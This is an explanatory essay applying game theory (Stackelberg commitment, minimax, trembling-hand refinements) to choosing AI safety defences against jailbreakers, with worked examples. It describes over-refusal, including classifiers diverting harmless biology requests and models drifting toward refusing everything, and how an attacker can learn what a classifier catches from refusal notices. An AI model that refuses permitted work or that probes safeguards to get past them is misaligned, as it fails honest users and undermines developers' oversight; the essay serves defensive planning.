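# Choosing AI safety defences against adversarial attackers: equilibrium refinements, worst-case strategies and red-teaming

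## The developer, the attacker and the basic terms of the game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Security agencies have used it since the late 2000s to plan patrols and inspections, because a guard posted at one door changes which door an intruder tries. AI developers have a similar planning problem. A company that releases a language model must choose most of its protections before it knows who will try to misuse the model, what they want, or how skilled they are. It can use people or other models to attack its own system beforehand and to find and measure the weak points, which is called red-teaming. Red-teaming does not settle which attackers to prepare for, but game theory can help with that choice.

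The game has two players. The developer, which most papers call the defender, chooses the safeguards. The attacker is anyone, from a state laboratory to a teenager, who tries to make the AI system do what those safeguards should prevent.

### What the developer chooses

Developers protect AI models with several layers of safeguards. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, inspect the model's inputs and outputs and can block either. Developers also monitor for abuse across many conversations, often after the fact. Access rules determine who can use which version of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly study and deploy combinations of these safeguards, but attackers still get past them at a high rate, and progress on worst-case robustness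 has been slow.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a defence that uses all the layers together. The company judged that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers over the traffic, searched offline for abuse, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards) in the cyber domain, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained the model to draw its refusal boundary more conservatively for users flagged as potentially high risk. The developer therefore chooses a rule that assigns a treatment to each combination of account and request.

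Every layer of defence has drawbacks, and honest users bear many of them. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a weaker model handled any request that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the requests were harmless. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut the biology diversions by about 85%. By the company's own later standard, most of the biology requests it diverted at launch did not need diverting. Anthropic had cast the net this wide on purpose, because it thought that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

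### What the attacker chooses, and what each side sees

An attacker chooses a target, a method and an amount of effort, and the amount can be zero. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, build a model around that last choice. The developer first pays for two things: a rate m at which it finds and fixes a given vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and a rate μ at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and picks a search effort a. If r is his productivity per unit of effort, he wins the race to the vulnerability with probability ra/(ra + m). The exploit then stays usable for 1/μ units of time on average, each worth v to him, and each unit of effort costs him c. His expected payoff is

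(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − c·a.

Majumdar and Chavan show that the attacker's best effort drops to zero once m·μ reaches vr/c. This condition doesn't depend on the developer's own loss from a break-in, which matters only when the developer decides whether that much protection is worth buying. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 follows a similar logic. The company thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is likely impossible, so it tries to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

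The developer moves first. It trains, tests and releases a system, and attackers then try to exploit it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg commitment, in which one player fixes a strategy and the other responds after observing it.

It is less clear how much the attacker observes. He sees the replies to his own prompts. With Fable 5 he also learns when a classifier has fired, because Anthropic tells users whenever it diverts a request. The notice is useful to honest users, but it also helps an attacker work out what the classifier catches. He does not see the offline monitoring, or how close his account is to being flagged. The developer has the text of the conversations, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. But the developer cannot see why a user is asking. People who develop live vaccines, for example,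 have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and Anthropic points out that a sophisticated attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

Modellers often simply assume what the attacker knows. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) study intrusions into computer networks and assume that the attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions, while the defender sees only alerts. They give three reasons: some attackers are insiders, nobody generally knows what an attacker knows, and the game becomes easier to solve. The first two are decent reasons for caution, but the third is a matter of convenience. An attacker may equally know very little, and strike without studying the defences because studying them takes a lot of resources.

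### Strategies and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A pure strategy is one definite plan, such as "put the checkpoint on the north road". A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over pure strategies, such as "north road 60% of days, south road 40%". Mixing is useful in security because an attacker who can predict where the checkpoint will be can take the other road.

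A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. It suits a situation where neither player sees the other's choice in advance. Commitment can lead somewhere else, and Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small example. One player picks a row, the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

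| | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a gives the row player a higher payoff than row b whatever the column player does (1 rather than 0, or 3 rather than 2). The column player can work this out, so he expects a and plays c. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 1.

Now suppose the row player publicly commits to choosing between a and b by tossing a fair coin. The column player then gets an average of 0.5 from either c or d. By convention, he breaks the tie in favour of the leader, here the row player, so he plays d and her average rises to 2.5. The convention matters little, because putting slightly more weight on b would make d strictly better for him. The row player gains by sometimes playing a row she would rather not play, but only because the column player believes she will stick to the coin. A released model is roughly this kind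 of commitment, though it holds only until the next update.

The two settings also require different knowledge. A developer that commits first has to know the attacker's payoffs to predict his response, while the attacker only has to observe the developer's strategy. If he cannot observe it, he has to know the developer's payoffs as well, to guess it. Korzhyk and colleagues find this last requirement much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that it may be why the deployed systems, which schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on American flights, use the Stackelberg model.

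In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. All other games are general-sum. The developer's minimax strategy is the defence whose worst possible expected loss is smallest (authors who count payoffs as gains call it maximin). In a two-player zero-sum game, minimax, Nash equilibrium and Stackelberg commitment all lead the developer to the same defence, but in a general-sum game they can lead to different ones.

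### The two-route example

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of scrutiny to allocate, such as hours of human review of suspicious conversations. Attacks can come by two routes. Route A leads to severe harm, such as help with planning a violent attack, and route B leads to fraud. The developer puts a share x of its scrutiny on A and the remaining 1−x on B. The attacker then chooses one route and makes one attempt.

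| | Developer's expected loss | Attacker's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on A (severe harm) | 10(1−x) | 3(1−x) |
| Attack on B (fraud) | 4x | 6x |

The brackets assume that scrutiny stops attacks in proportion to its share. If the developer spends a share x of its scrutiny on A, an attack on A gets through with probability 1−x. An attack on B meets the remaining 1−x of scrutiny, so it gets through with probability x, which is why x appears in the bottom row. Real scrutiny surely has diminishing returns, and no amount of it stops every attack, but the linear assumption keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

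The other four numbers are the stakes, and all of them are invented. The developer loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 4 if an attack on B succeeds, so severe harm is two and a half times as bad as fraud. The attacker gains 3 from success on A and 6 from success on B, on the assumption that fraud is profitable and violence mostly is not. A failed attack gives both sides 0. The stakes leave out what the attacker spends on an attack. If he had to spend 1 to attack A, his expected gain there would be 3(1−x) − 1.

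If a reviewer can check a conversation for only one of the two dangers, the share x can instead be read as the probability that the reviewer checks for A. The formulas stay the same, but the pure strategies are then x = 1 and x = 0, and every value in between is a mixed strategy.

An even split, x = ½, shows why the game is not zero-sum. If the attacker targets A, the developer loses 5 and the attacker gains 1.5. If he targets B, the developer loses 2 and the attacker gains 3. The developer would much rather face the fraud, B, and the attacker would also rather commit it. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would prefer the attack that hurts the developer most. Changing the units of the attacker's payoffs, by doubling them all or adding a constant, does not change his preference for B.

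Real security problems also tend not to be zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues note that this is true of the games behind the deployed systems. Citing earlier work on terrorism, they explain that an attacker also cares about things that barely affect the defender, such as the cost of mounting the attack and its propaganda value.

### The prompt game

The other example is a single exchange. The attacker sends a prompt, the model answers, and a scoring system rates the answer. An unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and helpful answer scores up to +1. The set-up comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, in which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both sides. Their scores range from −1 to 1, and any score below zero counts as unsafe. The example here simplifies this by giving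 every unsafe answer −1. Refusals score 0 because the researchers consider a bare refusal safe but low in quality.

A model that refuses everything always scores 0. Refusing a harmless question forgoes up to one point, which is the loss that Fable 5's biology users bore. On this scale, one unsafe answer cancels one excellent answer. That may be tolerable for rude jokes but is hard to defend for biological weapons, so a developer that used such scores in practice would have to consider how large the penalty for an unsafe answer should be relative to the reward for an excellent one.

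The developer moves first, even though the attacker acts before the model answers, because training has already fixed a rule that gives the probability of each answer to every possible prompt. The attacker picks a prompt against that rule, and the model then applies the rule to that prompt.

Such a rule covers far more prompts than anyone will send. In a given equilibrium of the game, the prompts that the attacker might send and the model's replies to them are on the path of play. All other prompts and replies are off-path, meaning that they never occur if both players follow the equilibrium. Nash equilibrium places few constraints on off-path replies. A reply to a prompt that is never sent doesn't affect the model's average score, so the model gains nothing by improving it. The only constraint is indirect, because a bad enough reply would tempt the attacker to send that prompt.

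*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the exchange as a sequential game and adds the requirement that the model's reply be the best available for every prompt, including those the attacker is not expected to send. Conditions like this, which rule out some Nash equilibria, are called equilibrium refinements. Several assume that players "tremble", meaning that they make any move by mistake with some small probability.

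### Which attacker?

Liu and colleagues made the prompt game zero-sum, so the attacker's score is the negative of the model's. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that attackers and developers do not have exactly opposite aims. Under the zero-sum rule, an attacker succeeds by getting the model to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, but few real attackers want gibberish. Paulus and colleagues instead reward their attacker for getting the model to actually comply with a harmful request or to decline a harmless one.

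This disagreement comes from two different assumptions about how a capable attacker behaves. A rational attacker picks the attack that best serves his own aims, while a payoff-minimiser does whatever leaves the developer worst off, even at his own expense. In the two-route example with an even split, the rational attacker chooses fraud and the payoff-minimiser chooses severe harm. The two always act the same way in a zero-sum game, so papers that assume such a game don't have to choose between them.

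*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) shows how far the recommended defences can diverge, using an example in which a defender guards one of three targets. In the Nash equilibrium it reports, which assumes an attacker with aims of his own, the defender guards the targets with probabilities of about 31%, 47% and 22%. In the maximin strategy, which assumes an attacker who wants only to harm the defender, the probabilities are about 61%, 1% and 37%. The paper's payoffs imply that if the defender plays the Nash mix against this second kind of attacker, the attacker hits the first target and the defender's expected payoff is about −3.1. With the maximin mix, the expected payoff never falls below about −0.96, whatever he attacks.

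A large practical advantage of the worst-case assumption is that the developer does not need to know what the attacker wants. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) replaces the attacker's unknown payoffs with the negative of the defender's, which makes any two-player game zero-sum. Ganzfried objects that the resulting play is far too conservative, because it prepares for attacks that are not in the attacker's interest.

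But people have a poor record of guessing attackers' motives. Hammar and colleagues cite NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of Petya, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, and many organisations responded as they would to any extortionist. Its makers actually wanted destruction, not money, and the mistake delayed effective responses. The attackers were acting rationally, but the defenders had assumed the wrong payoffs for them.

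Attackers also make mistakes. The economist Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for choosing within limits of time, information and skill, and an attacker with these limits does not reliably find or choose the best attack. Ganzfried warns against reading this as stupidity, since an opponent who looks irrational may value the targets differently or have solved the game only approximately. In quantal response, a common model of such attackers, better attacks are more frequent but never certain. Another approach is to learn attackers' habits from data, though Ganzfried notes that this takes expertise and a large record of past play, which is often missing.

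A developer can prepare for the most damaging attacker, the most rational one or the most likely one, and each choice requires different information. To plan for the most damaging attacker, the developer needs to know only its own losses. For a rational attacker it needs to know the attacker's payoffs too, and for the most likely one it needs evidence of how attackers behave. When it launches a new model, a developer can roughly estimate its own losses and guess at what attackers want, but it has almost no evidence of what they will do with that model.

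## Computing a worst-case defence and counting its cost

The mathematics for turning a developer's estimated losses into a minimax strategy dates to 1928, when John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for zero-sum games.

### The minimax theorem and its linear program

In one version of the two-route example, a reviewer can check a conversation for only one danger, severe harm (A) or fraud (B). Suppose the developer has to announce a fixed rule before the attacker chooses a route. If the rule is "always check for A", the attacker can commit fraud and the developer loses 4. If it is "always check for B", the attacker can cause severe harm and the developer loses 10. The best fixed rule is therefore to check for A, which limits the developer's loss to 4. If the attacker had to announce his route first, the reviewer would check for it and the developer would lose nothing.

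Von Neumann showed that this disadvantage of going first disappears once both sides can randomise. Let L(p, q) be the developer's expected loss when it chooses among its safeguards with probabilities p and the attacker chooses among his attacks with probabilities q. If both lists are finite, then

min over p of (max over q of L(p, q)) = max over q of (min over p of L(p, q)).

On the left, the developer picks p first, and the attacker responds with whatever hurts the developer most. On the right, the attacker picks q first and the developer responds. Both orders lead to the same expected loss, which game theorists call the value of the game.

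A linear program finds the strategy that achieves this value. Linear programming is a standard method for minimising a quantity when all the constraints are linear inequalities. Here the quantity is a ceiling t on the developer's expected loss. Write L(i, j) for the loss when safeguard i meets attack j, and p(i) for the probability of safeguard i. The program is then:

minimise t, subject to Σ p(i)·L(i, j) ≤ t for every attack j, with the p(i) non-negative and adding up to 1.

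Each attack has one constraint, which requires the loss from that attack to be at most t, and the computer finds the smallest t that some mix of safeguards can achieve. In the two-route example, the constraints are 10(1−x) ≤ t for an attack on A and 4x ≤ t for an attack on B. As x grows, the loss on A falls and the loss on B rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving 10(1−x) = 4x gives x = 5/7 and a loss of 20/7, or about 2.86, on either route.

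The attacker's side of the calculation shows that the developer can't do better. Suppose the attacker targets A with probability 2/7. If the developer puts all its scrutiny on B, it loses 10 × 2/7 ≈ 2.86. If it puts all its scrutiny on A, it loses 4 × 5/7 ≈ 2.86, and every split in between gives the same loss. An attacker who wants only to hurt the developer can therefore always inflict 2.86, and x = 5/7 stops him from inflicting more.

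The calculation is also quick. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that linear programming finds maximin strategies (minimax, stated for gains) efficiently, while nobody knows a comparably fast algorithm for mixed Nash equilibria, even with two players. When a game has several Nash equilibria, the players may also aim for different ones and both get less than maximin would have guaranteed.

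But the guarantee covers only the attacks that have a constraint in the program. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) ran into this limit with a model that recognises handwritten digits. For 80 rounds, they attacked the model with altered images and then retrained it on those images. Each retrained version withstood the attack it had just been trained on, but not necessarily the others. A version trained for the worst case within that family of attacks did best overall, but it was less robust against a second family, generated by a neural network. Any list of attacks on a language model will have gaps, because users can type anything.

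### The price of the guarantee

Now suppose the attacker is rational, has the payoffs assumed in the example, and observes the developer's choice. He compares a gain of 3(1−x) on route A with 6x on route B, and the two are equal at x = 1/3. If x is lower, he attacks route A and the developer loses more than 6.67. If x is higher, he commits fraud (route B) and the developer loses 4x. The developer therefore wants the lowest x at which the attacker still chooses fraud. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks ties in the developer's favour, so the best commitment is x = 1/3.

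| | Scrutiny on A | Loss if he attacks A | Loss if he attacks B | Attacker's gain on A | Attacker's gain on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax | 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0.86 | 4.29 |
| Stackelberg commitment | 1/3 | 6.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |

Against this attacker, the developer loses 1.33 with the Stackelberg commitment and 2.86 with minimax. It accepts the extra loss of 1.52 in exchange for a guarantee, which reduces its loss from an attack by route A from 6.67 to 2.86. Minimax gives the lower average loss if more than two in seven attacks come by route A.

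Minimax also makes fraud more than twice as profitable, with a gain of 4.29 instead of 2. In reality, the higher profit would probably attract more fraudsters, which the example leaves out because it has only one attacker who makes one attempt.

A different weakness of the Stackelberg commitment is that it leaves no room for error about the attacker's payoffs. If success on A is worth 3.1 to him instead of 3, he prefers A at x = 1/3 and the developer loses 6.67. Raising x to 0.4 guards against such errors at little extra loss. The developer then loses 1.6 to fraud, and the attacker keeps choosing fraud as long as success on A is worth less than 4 to him.

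### Aumann and Maschler's puzzle

If the attacker cannot observe how the developer divides its scrutiny, the Nash equilibrium applies instead, and both sides have to stay unpredictable. The attacker is willing to vary his route only if both routes give him the same expected payoff, which again requires x = 1/3. The developer is willing to choose x = 1/3 only if shifting scrutiny between the routes would not reduce its loss, which requires the attacker to choose route A with probability 2/7. The developer's expected loss is then 2/7 × 6.67 + 5/7 × 1.33 = 2.86, the same loss that minimax would have guaranteed.

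The match arises because the attacker's probabilities in this equilibrium have to leave the developer indifferent. They therefore depend on the developer's losses, not the attacker's own gains, and are the same probabilities that an attacker who wanted only to cause harm would use. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, reports that the same match occurs under fairly general conditions in games where the players give every action some probability.

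The developer therefore has little reason to play its equilibrium strategy, x = 1/3, rather than x = 5/7. If the attacker chooses A with probability 2/7, the developer loses 2.86 whatever x it chooses. If the attacker chooses A with any other probability, the developer still loses 2.86 with x = 5/7 but could lose as much as 6.67 with x = 1/3.

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler raised this problem in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). Their example, as Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, gives it, lists the row player's payoff first, and payoffs are gains:

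| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, the column player chooses Left a third of the time, and the row player gets 2/3 on average. If she instead chooses Top a third of the time, she gets an average of 2/3 whatever the column player does. The equilibrium strategy gives her an average of only 1/2 if he always plays Right. Sorin sees no strong argument for playing the equilibrium if the players meet only once.

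*Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but found maximin preferable. Aumann was firmer in 1985, remarking that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted by Hargreaves Heap and Seven). The economist John Harsanyi had already argued in 1966 that rational players should use their maximin strategies in games of this kind, which he called "unprofitable". The two-route example is unprofitable for both sides, since the attacker can guarantee his equilibrium gain of 2 by attacking A with probability 2/3.

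van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, gives the standard argument for the other side. A theory that tells every player how to play has to recommend a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise someone who knows the theory gains by departing from it. In the two-route example, suppose the theory recommends maximin to both players. The attacker, expecting x = 5/7, would do better to commit fraud every time, and a developer that foresaw this would move its scrutiny to fraud. This is a sound objection to giving both sides the same advice. It has less force for a developer choosing only its own safeguards, because at x = 5/7 it loses 2.86 whether or not the attacker sees the strategy coming.

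Ismail also shows that adding a single action to a game can undermine the case for maximin. He starts from a similar game, in which the two players can guarantee themselves 3 and 4, and gives each of them an extra action called "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and an opponent who doesn't use it gets slightly less than 0. Nobody who expects to earn 3 or 4 would choose it. But because the opponent could, the ordinary actions no longer guarantee even 0, so maximin requires both players to use the trick and get 0. Similarly, if a security team adds a far-fetched but terrible attack to its list, that one attack can determine the whole defence.

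### When commitment and Nash strategies coincide

The developer's Stackelberg and Nash strategies are both x = 1/3, even though its losses differ. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this holds for a large class of security games. In these games the attacker picks one target, and protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker if he strikes there. (They call x = 1/3 the minimax strategy, because it minimises the attacker's best payoff. The strategy x = 5/7 is maximin in their terms.)

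The defender's Nash strategies can be proved to be exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. A defender who can commit to a strategy should also never leave him more than that minimum. If she did, she would have enough resources to protect each of his favourite targets somewhat better while keeping them his favourites. Better protection of the target he attacks always helps her, so her original commitment was not the best one.

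The second step works only if she can adjust the protection of each target freely. Korzhyk and colleagues require that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet this condition, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours.

In one of their examples, the defender does worse in the Nash equilibrium than she would if she could commit to a strategy. A single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker is interested only in the first pair, and the defender would much rather he attacked target 1. In the Nash equilibrium she always guards the first pair and he attacks target 2, which gives her a payoff of −2. If she can commit, she guards the first pair only half the time. Target 1 is then as attractive to him as target 2, and he attacks target 1, which gives her 9.5.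 An AI developer would have a similar problem if one filter covered two topics and the developer could not loosen it for one topic alone.

In their simulations, the commitment strategy was almost always also a Nash strategy, even without the condition. Exceptions became common once the attacker could strike several targets at once. This is a serious limitation for AI, because one person can open several accounts and try both routes in the same afternoon.

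When the two strategies coincide, the developer doesn't need to know whether a rational attacker can observe its safeguards, but it still needs to know what the attacker wants.

### Honest users and unavoidable losses

A minimax strategy is only as sensible as the losses used to compute it. If a model refuses everything in the prompt game, no attacker can push its payoff below 0. Refusing everything therefore looks ideal if the developer counts only losses from attacks, and models trained against an automated attacker can drift towards it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof about AI advisers in which an adviser that does nothing satisfies the condition for limiting harm.

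To correct this, the developer has to include honest users in its payoffs. Suppose that honest users and attackers send requests that look identical, and the model answers them with probability a. A share h of the requests is honest. Answering one of those gains 1 point, and answering an attacker loses k points. The average score is

a·(h − k(1−h)).

If k = 1, the model should answer whenever more than half of the requests are honest. If an unsafe answer does 99 times as much harm as a good answer does good, the model should answer only when more than 99% are honest. So the developer needs to estimate what share of requests are honest, which is the kind of knowledge that worst-case planning was supposed to make unnecessary.

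Minimax can also direct effort to places where it achieves little. Korzhyk and colleagues describe three targets that appeal equally to the attacker. Catching him is worth 1 to the defender at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, and failing to catch him is worth 0 at any of them. The worst-case strategy covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the defender is most likely to guard the target where catching him is worth least.

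A loss that no safeguard can prevent distorts the choice even more. Suppose the developer loses an extra 5 from any attack on A, even a failed one, because it has to investigate the attempt and report it to the authorities. The loss from an attack on A is now 5 + 10(1−x), while the loss from fraud is still 4x. Even with all the scrutiny on A, an attack there causes a loss of 5, more than the 4 from unchecked fraud. The minimax strategy is therefore x = 1, which leaves no scrutiny for fraud.

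Minimax regret, which Hargreaves Heap and Seven trace to Leonard Savage's 1951 work, avoids this result. A strategy's regret against a given attack is its loss minus the smallest loss the developer could have achieved knowing that attack was coming. The developer chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The smallest possible loss is 5 on route A and 0 on route B, so the regrets are 10(1−x) and 4x respectively. The extra 5 drops out, and the answer is again x = 5/7.

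| | x = 5/7 | x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if he attacks A | 7.86 | 5 |
| Loss if he attacks B | 2.86 | 4 |
| Regret if he attacks A | 2.86 | 0 |
| Regret if he attacks B | 2.86 | 4 |

Which rule is better depends on the attacker. If he wants to do as much damage as possible, he will attack A under either strategy, and x = 1 reduces the developer's loss by 2.86. If the developer doesn't know which attack is coming, it makes little sense to give up defending against fraud because of a loss the developer can't prevent.

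A drawback of minimax regret is that options the developer would never choose can change its recommendation. Suppose an all-or-nothing emergency plan would eliminate the whole loss from an attack on A, including the extra 5, but raise the loss from fraud to 20. The developer rejects the plan because its regret is 20 if fraud occurs. But because the plan would have avoided the extra 5, that 5 now counts as regret under every other strategy. The regret on route A becomes 5 + 10(1−x), and the recommendation moves back to x = 1.

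### Players who cannot compute their strategies

These solutions all assume that both sides can do the calculations. Mattsson and colleagues study a zero-sum game in which an attacker and a defender both know the payoffs but have limited computing power, and an AI with no such limits gives advice. The advice is public because the AI cannot tell which of the two is asking.

Linear programming solves a zero-sum game in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. Mattsson and colleagues first prove that finding a minimax strategy is still as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that the hardest of these problems have to be worked through step by step, so that adding processors doesn't help much.

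Once one side's optimal strategy is known, the other's is much easier to find. In the two-route example, suppose the attacker's only aim is to hurt the developer, and he learns that the developer's optimal strategy is x = 5/7. Both routes then give the developer an expected loss of 2.86, so the attacker's optimal strategy uses both. To find the probability q of attacking A that leaves the developer indifferent between checking only A and checking only B, he solves 4(1−q) = 10q, which gives q = 2/7. In larger games he must solve more linear equations, but many processors can share that work. The shortcut applies to almost all zero-sum games, except those with certain exact ties between payoffs.

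Mattsson and colleagues conclude that an AI adviser cannot meet three conditions at once:

- It always tells the defender enough to find her optimal strategy.
- In at least one game, it leaves the attacker unable to find his.
- It gives everyone the same advice.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve the linear equations. Vetting users in advance is one way to break this assumption, because the AI can then advise defenders separately. OpenAI did something like this when it restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

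The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because a defender who plays her optimal strategy in a zero-sum game is guaranteed at least the game's value, however much the attacker knows. If the advice she follows is public, she loses only the extra she would have gained from his mistakes. Against a skilled attacker that loss may be almost nothing, but most attackers are less skilled, and a developer probably benefits from their errors every day.

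A second example from the same work involves a much harder calculation. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and an attacker strikes one target with strength equal to half the guards' total. His best strategy depends on whether the guards can be split into two groups of equal strength. If they cannot, he should choose each target half the time. If they can, he should strike the first target two-thirds of the time, because a coin toss settles a tie there, while the defender wins ties at the second. No fast method is known for deciding whether an equal split exists when there are many guards. But the defender's optimal strategy uses an equal split whenever there is one, so an attacker who learns her strategy can tell whether one exists without doing the calculation himself.

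Mattsson and colleagues also consider advice about facts that neither side knows. One of their games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI reveals everything, the defender wins half the time, as she would with no advice. If it reveals the situation only in the two cases where knowing helps her, she wins three-quarters of the time.

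Being able to reveal good news can also hurt a defender when the game is not zero-sum. In another of their examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who cannot tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. If an AI can publicly prove that she is strong, it does so whenever she is, the attacker stays away, and her payoff rises to 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker infers that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, so she would be better off if the AI could commit to never disclosing her strength. A developer that publishes its red-teaming results only when they are good runs a similar risk, because attackers can learn to treat a missing report as a sign of weakness and attack.

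## Choosing among equilibria by their response to unexpected moves

A zero-sum game can have many minimax strategies. All of them give the developer the same guarantee, and a linear-programming solver just returns one of them. But they can differ a lot in how well the developer does when an attacker makes a move he would never make in equilibrium. Since the 1960s, game theorists have proposed equilibrium refinements that choose among equilibria by their off-path moves. Most of them assume that a player makes a small mistake, and they differ mainly in who makes it and when.

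### Why an equilibrium can include bad replies

In the zero-sum version of the prompt game, the attacker wants to minimise the model's score. Suppose he has two prompts. One asks for something harmful, and the best reply is a refusal, which scores 0. The other sounds alarming but has a safe and helpful answer that scores 0.8. If the model gives that answer, the attacker does better with the harmful prompt, so the alarming-sounding one is off-path.

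Suppose the model answers the alarming-sounding prompt unsafely with probability q, and well otherwise. Its average score on that prompt is 0.8(1−q) − q = 0.8 − 1.8q. The attacker gains by switching to that prompt only if this score is below 0, which requires q to be more than 4/9. A model that answers the prompt unsafely 40% of the time is therefore still playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. The strategy is also minimax, because the average score is at least 0 whichever prompt arrives. But if an attacker sends the alarming-sounding prompt by mistake, the model scores 0.08 on average, instead of the 0.8 it would get by always answering well.

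In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) point out that this weakness matters whenever people use equilibrium strategies against real opponents, who make mistakes.

### Subgame perfection

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed the first widely used refinement in 1965, to deal with empty threats. The payoffs below come from an example by van Damme, with a story added. A developer can release a product or withhold it. An attacker would profit if the developer withheld it, and he threatens to sabotage it if it is released, although sabotage would hurt him too.

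| | Developer's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer withholds | 1 | 3 |
| Developer releases, attacker backs down | 3 | 1 |
| Developer releases, attacker sabotages | 0 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the attacker plans to sabotage any release, so the developer withholds the product. The plan doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff because he never has to carry it out. But if the developer did release the product, the attacker would get 1 by backing down and 0 by sabotaging it. A developer that expects him to act in his own interest should ignore the threat.

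A subgame is a part of the game that can be analysed on its own and that begins where the player about to move knows everything that has happened. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In games without hidden information, the analyst can find one by working backwards from the last decisions. Here the attacker would back down, so the developer releases. Wen and colleagues impose this kind of condition when they require the model to give its best reply to every prompt.

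Subgame perfection assumes that each player expects the other to act rationally from now on, whatever he has done before. Van Damme describes a long dispute over whether this makes sense, since somebody who has just made an irrational move may well make another. Selten himself gave an awkward example in 1978. A chain store has branches in many towns, and a different rival in each town decides whether to open a competing shop. The store can start a price war or accept the competition. In the last town it has no future rivals to deter, so it accepts. Rivals can work this out, so a price war in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either, and the same argument applies back to the first town. Yet most people would expect the store to fight early on to scare off later rivals. Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may explain little about how people actually behave. Other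 economists blamed the model, and showed that if there is even a tiny chance that the store likes fighting, it should fight while many towns remain.

A developer has the same difficulty when an attacker does something unexpected. The attacker may be incompetent, or the developer may have misunderstood what the attacker wants.

A separate problem is that subgame perfection rules out very little when information is hidden. In one of Farina and Sandholm's examples, a player can make either of two mistakes, and his opponent sees that he has made one but not which. One reply gives her a payoff of 5 in both cases, while the other gives her 0 or 1. Subgame perfection still allows the worse reply, because she doesn't know which mistake he made and so no subgame begins at her move. A language model is in a similar position when it sees a prompt but not the sender's intentions.

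### Trembling hands

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, proposed a stronger condition. He altered the game so that players take every available action at each decision with at least some small probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that Nash equilibria of the altered game approach as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Selten proved that at least one exists in every finite game in which players don't forget what they knew or did, and that all such equilibria are subgame perfect.

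If the attacker in the prompt game sends the alarming-sounding prompt by mistake with probability ε, an unsafe reply to it lowers the model's average score, however small ε is, so the model must always give the good answer. In the sabotage game, the developer might release the product by mistake, so planning on sabotage lowers the attacker's expected payoff.

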